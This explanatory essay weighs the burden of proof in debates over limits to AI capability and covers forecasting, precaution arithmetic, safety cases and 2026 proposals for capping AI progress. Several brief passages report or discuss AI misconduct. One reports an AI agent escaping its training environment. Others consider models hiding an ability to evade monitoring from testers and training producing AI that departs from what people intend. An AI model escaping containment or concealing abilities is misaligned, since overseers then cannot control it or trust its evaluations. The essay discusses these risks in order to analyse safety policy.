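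A prediction by the American historian Henry Adams is a good example of how forecasts of unlimited growth fail. In the early 1900s, Adams noticed that coal extraction kept doubling. He turned this into a law of acceleration, later extended the law to human thought, and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

But sceptics have made the same kind of mistake. The forecaster Theodore Modis fitted an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off, to the spread of the internet in the early 2000s. He expected the share of people online to settle at around 72 per cent, but in the United States it later passed 90 per cent. Fisher and Severini point out that an S-curve suits a percentage, which can't exceed 100, but that anyone who fits one to the whole history of technology has already assumed that progress levels off.

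The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that each technology levels off, but he expects each to be replaced by one that improves faster, so that overall progress stays exponential. Past replacements don't guarantee that engineers will always find another, and the same is true of cranes.

Fisher and Severini's list is too demanding for more modest claims. A machine can exceed people at mathematics even if technology stops improving exponentially. Since the Riemann hypothesis was proved, nobody has needed a theory of history to argue this.

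### Would a ceiling just above us be a coincidence?

Optimists also argue, from the coincidence mentioned earlier, that the burden of proof falls on their opponents. *Plenty of Room Above Us* describes human ability as a "narrow, accidental, temporary marker" left by evolution, not a natural plateau. If evolution set the human level while physics and mathematics set the limit, anyone who says the two nearly coincide must explain why.

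In a simple model, the best human scores 1 on a scale of capability, and the ceiling is equally likely to lie in any of the twelve orders of magnitude between 1 and 10¹². The chance that the ceiling is within ten times the human level is then one in twelve, or about 8 per cent. The chance that it is within twice the human level is 2.5 per cent, and the chance that it is more than a thousand times the human level is 75 per cent.

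The obvious objection is that the answer depends on the range, which nobody knows:

| Highest ceiling allowed | Chance it is within 10 times the best human | Chance it is above 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 0% |
| 10⁶ | 17% | 50% |
| 10¹² | 8% | 75% |
| 10²⁴ | 4% | 88% |

A sceptic can choose the first row and an optimist the last. Giving equal chances to infinitely many orders of magnitude wouldn't avoid this choice, because those chances can't add up to 100 per cent. The model also assumes that there is a ceiling, so it can't support the claim that capability is unlimited.

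The estimate also depends on the choice of scale. If the twelve orders of magnitude measure useful computation, and capability grows only with its cube root, the same range of possible ceilings spans four orders of magnitude of capability. The chance that the ceiling lies within ten times the best human's capability then rises from 8 to 25 per cent.

The argument also needs the human level and the ceiling to have separate causes, which isn't always true. Evolution sometimes runs into physics. A rod cell in the human eye can respond to a single photon, the smallest possible amount of light, so in that respect nobody could build a more sensitive one. (A telescope still sees much fainter objects than the eye does, because it collects light over a larger area.)

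The numbers therefore prove little, but the argument does show that a ceiling just above the human level isn't a neutral starting assumption. Anyone who proposes one is claiming that the limit falls in a narrow range, and needs evidence for that claim for each task.

### How unlikely was transformative AI?

*Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), by Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, examines the common reaction that predictions about AI are too wild to believe. Karnofsky used "transformative AI" to mean a system powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, for example by automating scientific research. He thinks people usually react this way because they compare a claim with a large class of similar ones. A founder who says their company will become the next Google has a heavy burden of proof, because almost no company does.

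One such comparison starts from the number of centuries. If humanity's future is as long as its past, there are between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries in total, and one picked at random has at most a 0.1 per cent chance of being the most important. Karnofsky puts the chance that this century is the most important at 15 to 30 per cent. He replies that this century is far from random, since the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history combined. He concedes that other evidence still has to close a gap of about a hundredfold.

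A different comparison gives a much lighter burden. It ignores how AI works and asks only how long people have tried to build it. After n years of failure, a classic rule of probability puts the chance of success within the next m years at

m ÷ (n + m + 1).

If the effort began in 1956, then by 2021 people had tried for 65 years, and the rule gives a 19 per cent chance of success by 2036. If they had tried for 10,000 years, the chance would be 0.15 per cent. Failure for a few decades is weak evidence that a task will take much longer. An Open Philanthropy report that refined this method estimated 8 per cent by 2036 and 20 per cent by 2100. These estimates depend less on the starting date than one might expect, because even over 10,000 years a large share of all the research and computation would fall in the coming decades.

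Karnofsky thought the chance of the forecast coming true by 2100 was about two thirds. Raising the probability from 20 per cent to that level requires evidence that is eight times as likely if the forecast is true as if it is false, far less than the 99 times that a 1 per cent claim needs. Some evidence of this kind has appeared since, such as the growing share of research tasks that OpenAI's agents complete without help.

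The writer Magnus Vinding replied to Karnofsky in an online comment thread that economic history supports more doubt. Since 1965 the world economy had doubled three times, but its annual growth rate had fallen from about 6 per cent to about 3. Apart from rare fluctuations, Vinding could find no earlier case in which growth was slower after three doublings, and he suggested that the fastest growth may be behind us. He also cited the slowdown in computer hardware. Karnofsky agreed that the economic slowdown was important and said he had taken it into account. He thought the broad trends make transformative AI plausible but do not strongly imply it.

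They disagree mainly about how much weight to give economic trends. Vinding's point is a good reason not to treat a growth explosion as the default, but it has less bearing on capability, because machines could become far better than people at proving theorems while the world economy continued to grow at 3 per cent.

None of this reduces the burden of proof on those who claim that machine capability can grow without limit. Automating research requires only finite capability, and Karnofsky's comparisons only concern when someone will build a machine that can do it.

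### One standard for both sides

Doctors held on for too long to the view that excess stomach acid caused ulcers, and they dismissed evidence that a bacterium was responsible. A trial in 1988 showed that antibiotics worked, but the US National Institutes of Health didn't accept them as the standard treatment until 1994. A FutureLearn course uses the case to show what happens when scientists place too heavy a burden of proof on a new theory. An established view can have a high prior because of the evidence for it, but coming first is no reason to raise that prior.

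A related mistake is to hold a claim you dislike to a strict standard that you don't apply elsewhere, which Scott Alexander calls an "isolated demand for rigour". A sceptic makes this mistake by refusing to call any machine smarter than a person until intelligence has a unit, while calling chimpanzees smarter than mice. So does an optimist who demands a mathematical proof of a ceiling but accepts a line on a chart as proof that there isn't one. Neither Chollet's view of human efficiency nor the opposite view of Davidson and colleagues rests on a measurement, so a reader who dismisses one for that reason should dismiss the other too.

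Pinker likewise warns that imagination misleads in both directions. In the exchange Aaronson published, Pinker admitted that he would have expected machines to outperform human drivers years earlier. Driving has a simple goal, and the car's controls allow only three kinds of movement, yet in 2022 he thought success was still years or decades away. Aaronson replied that the best prototypes already seemed close to human drivers in safety. People have also erred in the other direction, as when they declared moon landings impossible. How easily someone can picture a vastly superhuman machine is poor evidence of whether engineers can build one or whether capability has a ceiling.

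### What a crane is evidence for

A commenter named Sandro made almost exactly the crane argument in response to that exchange. He wrote that machines have already passed human strength and that the same trend seems to be under way for intelligence, "with no sign of levelling out". He added that physical limits would eventually stop it, though far above the human level.

The comparison refutes the objection that people can't build a machine that exceeds its builders. The SK6000 crane is a counterexample, and one counterexample is enough to disprove a general rule. If thinking is a physical process, the comparison also supports the possibility of machines that think better than we do.

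Crane strength is weak evidence about how far machine intelligence will advance. The SK6000 crane would lift exactly as much whether machine intelligence had no ceiling or could never exceed twice the human level, so its strength can't favour either hypothesis.

Cranes could still be one item in a longer list. If someone wrote down ten abilities in advance and machines went on to surpass people at nine of them, the rule that Karnofsky's comparison relied on would give an 83 per cent chance that machines would also surpass people at an eleventh ability of the same kind. But people who cite cranes, steam drills and aeroplanes choose them after the machines have succeeded, and leave out failures such as the nuclear-powered vacuum cleaner.

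The comparison can't supply a rate either, because tonnes have no counterpart in thinking. It also can't show that AI has no limit, because every crane has a maximum load. If everything about cranes applied to AI, each AI design would have a ceiling too.

### A burden for each claim

The claim that machines can exceed humans now needs little further defence. One working machine is enough to prove it for a particular task, and such machines exist for arithmetic, chess and at least some research mathematics. AI Impacts (2022) argues more generally that superhuman AI seems physically possible, which suggests that people can build it. It adds that current methods already produce many human-like abilities, so it would be surprising if matching people required completely different methods. The burden of proof has moved to anyone who claims that machines can never beat us at a particular task. They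 can meet it for noughts and crosses, which people already play perfectly, but they would need an equally clear reason for scientific research.

Anyone who claims a wide margin must specify the task, the scale and the size of the margin. Engineers have done so for lifting and arithmetic. Nobody has done so for science or strategy, but the evidence of headroom makes the claim plausible enough that ordinary good evidence should establish it. Some of that evidence is private. *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* notes that tax authorities ask taxpayers to document their own income because they have the records. By the same reasoning, an AI company that cites its progress as proof of what scaling can do should publish the figures. OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, for example, still doesn't include the compute used for each model.

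Those who claim that capability has no limit carry the heaviest burden of proof, because they have to rule out every possible ceiling. They also have to name a scale on which endless improvement means something, and explain how improvement could continue when any finite amount of matter has a maximum rate of computation. Nobody has done this, and many optimists don't try. AISafety.info's *Human-level is not the limit*, for example, predicts only that AI will surpass human level by a wide margin.

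Critics who say only that some limit exists can easily defend that claim, because physics limits computation. Those who put the limit just above the human level have to say exactly where it is and why. The proof about matrix multiplication gives both for one task. Kaplan and colleagues at least gave a figure when they conjectured in 2020 where language models might stop improving, so results from later models could prove it wrong. No result could refute a critic who says that progress must level off soon without saying at which task or at what level.

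## How should forecasts and safety decisions treat an unproven limit?

Nobody knows whether machine capability has a ceiling, but people still have to make forecasts and decisions that depend on the answer. An investor deciding whether to fund a data centre and a government considering limits on AI training can't wait for optimists or sceptics to prove their case. Both can instead give each possible ceiling a probability and work out what follows.

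### Spreading probability over ceilings

Suppose that the best human researcher scores 1 on some scale of research ability, and that the ceiling for machines is at 1.5, at 100 or at 1 million. For each ceiling, a forecaster estimates the chance that machines will pass certain levels within ten years. All the figures here are invented:

| Level to pass | If the ceiling is 1.5 | If it is 100 | If it is 1 million |
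|---|---|---|---|
| The best human | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| 10 times the best human | 0% | 40% | 50% |
| 1,000 times the best human | 0% | 0% | 10% |

The forecast for each level is the average of its row, weighted by how probable each ceiling is. A sceptic might give the three ceilings probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 per cent. The sceptic's chance that machines pass 10 times the best human is then 0.2 × 40 + 0.1 × 50, or 13 per cent. An optimist might choose 10, 30 and 60 per cent instead:

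| Level to pass | Sceptic's forecast | Optimist's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The best human | 83% | 89% |
| 10 times the best human | 13% | 42% |
| 1,000 times the best human | 1% | 6% |

The forecasters disagree sharply about the ceiling but nearly agree that machines will pass the best human. If the optimist removed the ceiling of 1 million, these forecasts would hardly change, because machines are very unlikely to get near 1 million within ten years. So a forecaster who looks only a decade ahead can usually ignore the claim that capability has no limit.

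Now suppose a machine scores 2. This rules out the ceiling of 1.5, so the sceptic must divide the 70 per cent probability given to that ceiling between the other two possibilities. Even if nothing else changes, the sceptic's forecast for the tenfold level rises from 13 to 43 per cent, while the optimist's rises only from 42 to 47.

### February 2020 and March 2020

Aaronson described jumps of this kind in his 2022 exchange with Pinker. He used two months from the start of the Covid pandemic to name two reactions to a fast-growing, poorly understood phenomenon. In "February 2020 mode", people notice that a simple extrapolation has the new thing taking over the world, find this absurd, and feel obliged to explain what is wrong with the argument. In "March 2020 mode", they decide the extrapolation was right and ask why nobody prepared earlier.

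Aaronson thinks February mode is often better, at least for outsiders. Many disease outbreaks fizzle out, and the Y2K computer bug did little damage. But the two modes are only a month apart, and a single argument or example can move a reasonable person from one to the other. He put himself at about 26 February, and was about to spend a year at OpenAI working on the theory of AI safety.

Pinker called the growth of a pandemic an unhelpful analogy for AI, because it treats intelligence as a stuff that comes in amounts. The number of infected people is indeed much easier to measure than intelligence. But an epidemic also has an undisputed ceiling, since it can't infect more people than there are, and health officials who know this still have no reason to wait. If 1,000 people in a country of 60 million have a disease and the number doubles every three days, it will pass a million in 30 days,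 and the size of the population can't stop it until about day 48.

Forecasters may also disagree less than they seem to. Aaronson noted that Scott Alexander and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of scaling, had bet on what AI could do by 2030. Their probabilities were much closer together than one would expect from their rhetoric.

### How forecasters did

Forecasts of AI progress from the past 18 months were mostly too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared his own predictions and other people's with what happened:

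| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath (mathematics) | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
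| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | 2026 |

Superforecasters, the people with the best record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. AI's progress in mathematics surprised almost everyone. Todd had given AI a 7 per cent chance of solving such a problem by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted it, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

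Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he couldn't tell in early 2025 whether the faster trend would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also failed to see that when scores grow by steady multiples, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is as big a step as one from 10 to 20.

These results are mainly evidence about speed. In the example above, they are a reason to raise the chances in the first table and to give less weight to a ceiling just above the human level, at least in mathematics. Like the steady loss curves, they don't help distinguish a ceiling of 100 from one of 1 million.

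The six misses are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they are not independent if one unexpected speed-up made most of the forecasts too low. Forecasters who now correct for their mistake could overshoot when progress next slows. Todd's own median forecast for AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026, $225 billion, may prove too high. Most forecasters were also right to expect no large effects on employment or the size of the economy by now.

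### When an unproven danger justifies a precaution

A fruit grower can pay $1,000 to protect an orchard overnight from a frost that would destroy $20,000 worth of fruit. Doing nothing costs, on average, the chance of frost multiplied by $20,000. The two options cost the same at a 5 per cent chance, so the grower should pay whenever the chance is higher. At 10 per cent, paying is the right decision even though frost will probably not come.

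Protection often reduces a danger without removing it. If a precaution costs C, the loss would be L, and the precaution lowers the chance of that loss from p to q, it is worth taking when

p − q > C/L.

Suppose a programme of safety tests costs $1 billion and an AI catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The tests are worth their cost if they lower the chance of catastrophe by more than a tenth of a percentage point. If they lower it from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent, they save $2 billion on average, so even someone who is 99 per cent sure there will be no catastrophe should pay for them.

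The rule also shows when a dispute about ceilings affects a decision. Suppose that a catastrophe becomes possible only when machines are ten times as capable as the best human, and that passing this level brings a 2 per cent chance of one. The sceptic, who gives machines a 13 per cent chance of getting there, puts the risk at 0.26 per cent. The optimist, at 42 per cent, puts it at 0.84. Consider precautions that would halve the risk:

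| Cost of the precaution as a share of the loss | Sceptic (risk falls by 0.13 points) | Optimist (risk falls by 0.42 points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Take it | Take it |
| 0.3% | Don't | Take it |
| 1% | Don't | Don't |

Only in the middle row do they need to settle their disagreement about the ceiling before they can agree on what to do.

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, reject the argument that because we don't understand intelligence, we needn't worry about AI. They point out that safety methods may take longer to develop than people expect, and they compare waiting for clear danger to buying a fire extinguisher once the house is on fire. This is a good answer to people who treat uncertainty as a reason to do nothing, but it doesn't show that any particular precaution works. The computer scientist Michael Littman, whom they quote, said in 2015 that designing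 safeguards against such a vague threat was like engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars. In the formula, a safeguard that doesn't work leaves p and q equal, so it isn't worth adopting. Littman's objection is weaker now, because engineers can test safeguards on existing AI systems.

### Invented probabilities, delay and paralysis

The rule is easy to abuse, because a large enough loss L seems to justify any precaution. If a catastrophe would cost a quadrillion dollars, lowering its chance by one in a million is worth $1 billion. Nobody can measure a chance that small for an event that has never happened. A critic could just as easily invent a one-in-a-million chance that the precaution causes the catastrophe, which would cancel the benefit. A probability therefore needs support besides the size of the loss.

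Even a carefully argued probability can be too high. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere distrusts long chains of reasoning built on imperfect concepts. He separates the probability an argument gives from the probability someone should hold after allowing for the argument's flaws. Suppose an argument implies a 50 per cent risk, you are 40 per cent confident in its concepts, and you would put the risk at 2 per cent without them. Your overall estimate should be 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 2, or about 21 per cent. Sempere also worries that a small, clever community has spent years looking for arguments that AI is dangerous, while no comparable group has looked for counterarguments.

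After all this discounting, Sempere still put the chance of an AI catastrophe that ends or permanently cripples humanity at about 10 per cent. That figure is a judgement too, but it comes from a doubter and is far above the thresholds in the table. The objection works against tiny probabilities that someone made up to win an argument, but not against a risk of several per cent that informed sceptics also accept.

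Delaying AI can also lead to deaths. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Suppose AI's treatments would save a million lives a year, and slowing AI down by a year would delay them by a year. The slowdown would be worth it if it lowered the probability of a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people alive by more than one in 8,000. If the catastrophe would kill 10 million people, the probability would have to fall by more than 10 percentage points. A delay can also increase the risk, for example if a careful developer stops and a careless one takes the lead.

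Some versions of the precautionary principle would forbid any activity until someone proves it safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that a rule this strict forbids everything, including precautions. Nobody can prove that slowing AI is safe, since a slower AI industry might fail to prevent the next pandemic. The cost-loss rule avoids this problem because it weighs the dangers of acting and of not acting in the same way.

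### How much capability a disaster needs

Proving that AI capability has a ceiling would make us safer only if the ceiling was below the dangerous level. If an AI system could cause a catastrophe once it was ten times as capable as people, a ceiling at 100 times or 1 million times would protect us no better than having no ceiling. Similarly, a crane that can lift 6,000 tonnes can kill someone by dropping a load of one tonne.

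AI systems can also do harm without exceeding human ability. Pinker doesn't expect an all-powerful machine, but he warned in 2022 that systems designed to replace workers may cause mass unemployment, systems that sort people may do so unfairly, and criminals may exploit systems designed to fool people. He expects each danger to need its own mix of policies and technical fixes, as falls, fires and drownings do. A system only as good as a competent human hacker could still do enormous damage if someone ran thousands of copies.

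Milder dangers might give useful warning of worse ones. Sempere accepts that an arbitrarily capable machine would be very dangerous, but doubts that this tells us much about the near future, because long-run dangers may first appear in a limited form. In 2019 the AI researcher Rohin Shah, whom Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote, similarly expected AI systems to fail in lesser ways before failing in ways that could cause extinction, and expected people to learn from the lesser failures. If so, governments can begin with cheap precautions and add expensive ones as evidence of danger grows. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that nobody can count on this. The plan works only if early failures are visible and resemble later ones, and if developers fix the causes and not just the symptoms.

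At least one developer has reacted to such a warning. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from its closed training environment. The journalist Ana Maria Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the company said the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

### What a safety case has to prove

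In some dangerous industries, the law puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to operate. Britain has required offshore oil and gas operators to write safety cases since the 1990s, following an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform that killed 167 people in 1988. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. The regulator checks the operator's argument for flaws.

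An AI developer could argue that a model isn't capable of causing a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, or that it wouldn't try. For the first argument, the developer has to show only that one model, with the tools now available, can't do certain dangerous things. That is a much narrower limit than the one disputed in the crane debate.

Even this is hard to show by testing. Suppose a model fails a dangerous task in 300 independent attempts. Testers can then be 95 per cent confident that its success rate is below 1 per cent, but not that it is zero. A model with a success rate of 0.5 per cent has a 22 per cent chance of failing all 300 times, yet it would almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in a million, testers would need about 3 million failures in a row.

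A crane that safely holds 125 tonnes at a given distance will also hold 100, so one heavy test covers all the lighter loads. AI abilities are too uneven to test this way, because a model that fails one hacking task may succeed at another that people find harder. The model may also improve after the tests, when its developer trains it further or lets it run for longer, so the developer has to keep the safety case up to date.

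### Amodei's rules for the next model

AI companies asked for legal duties of this sort in late 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the most advanced AI. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the government could block training runs or releases, and that a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one.

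The waiting period would limit how often AI can contribute to its own improvement. If training a large model takes three months and a company immediately uses each new model to build the next, it can produce about four generations a year. With the wait, it can produce only about two. But people and older models could start work on the next model during the wait, so the real slowdown might be smaller. The rule also doesn't limit how much each generation improves on the last. Its advantage is that nobody needs to know whether capability has a ceiling, or where it is, to apply the rule.

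Amodei opposes a complete stop to AI development. He thinks a pause is infeasible, would deprive people of great benefits and might let authoritarian states build advanced AI first. He also believes that developers can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Under this approach, the industry would keep developing AI unless evidence of danger appeared, though each model would have to pass tests.

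Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei merely asserts that the right choices can make the risks very small. He considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". He is right about the burden of proof, because a company that says it can make a dangerous technology safe should provide evidence. But he and Amodei agree on much of what the law should be. Both want states to be free to pass stricter rules than the federal ones, and companies to remain liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they have followed the rules.

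### A limit that people choose

On 30 November, the day Amodei published his essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to set these limits. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improved. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

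Unlike a natural ceiling, which no one can exceed, a chosen limit works only if developers obey it. People need a chosen limit only if the natural ceiling is too high to protect them.

Such a limit has an advantage over a general pause, which imposes the same burden whether or not dangerous machines are possible. If sceptics are right that the ceiling is just above the human level, AI will never reach the higher thresholds, and a rule tied to them will require little beyond testing. If optimists are right, the rule will apply when it is needed. Both could therefore accept it without first agreeing about the ceiling.

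But the proposal lacks essential details. Constantin reports that it doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies comply, or what would happen if one didn't. It says only that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. The education writer Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh in principle, since a limit that moves only when a developer passes a hard test is still a limit, but no developer can fail the test until someone specifies it.

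### What should the limit measure?

OpenAI wants to measure progress by perplexity, which is pretraining loss in another form. According to Constantin, the company considers it the "closest approximation of model IQ" that it has. A week earlier, Pachocki had suggested that companies use perplexity and other measurements to set common limits. Mowshowitz reports that Pachocki published OpenAI's own scores, even though they would help competitors, because he thought shared safety standards were urgent.

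According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report, Kaplan replied with Anthropic's scores and offered to work together on shared measures, but he sees three drawbacks in a limit based on pretraining loss. The first is that pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model learns later through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 but scored lower on Anthropic's measure of overall capability, 137 to 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

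The second drawback Kaplan names is that a company could easily cheat by changing its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. The third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce AI that departs from what people intend. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica reports that Anthropic also worries that companies could use the time before the next threshold to find better ways of training.

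In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov roughly estimates that a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of AI progress, if the pattern among models that anyone can download also holds for the leading companies' models. Ivanov isn't sure the pattern would hold, especially once a limit made other kinds of training the only way forward. On this estimate, a limit would slow the growth of capability but not stop it.

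Kaplan also suggests tracking a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures are much closer to the dangers, but they are harder to take, since a model that is good at evading monitoring might hide that ability from its testers.

### Who pays for the proof, and who judges it?

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. According to VandeHei and Allen, Sacks argued that audits and evaluators are fixed costs that a giant company with a single family of models can absorb. He thinks the rules could not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

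His point about fixed costs is sound. If a full safety audit cost $10 million, it would take less than 0.02% of Anthropic's annual revenue, which according to Todd was running at about $65 billion in September 2026. For Magic, the small company that trained a competitive model for about $500,000, the audit would cost 20 times as much as the training.

Lawmakers would do better to base an exemption on capability than on cost, because Magic's result shows that a cheap model can be highly capable. VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates have long worried about small models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. Under a capability-based exemption, every model would take a short, inexpensive test, and only those that showed dangerous abilities would need a full audit. The charge of regulatory capture concerns who would gain from the rules, so it can be true even if the danger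 is real.

Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also distrusts Amodei's role, but he wants more regulation. He agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, and he points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to go public. He doesn't think the industry should police itself. A safety case is also a form of self-policing if the developer both writes it and decides whether it is good enough. At the start of December 2026, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Congress had passed no law to change this, and the companies had signed only a voluntary accord at the White House.
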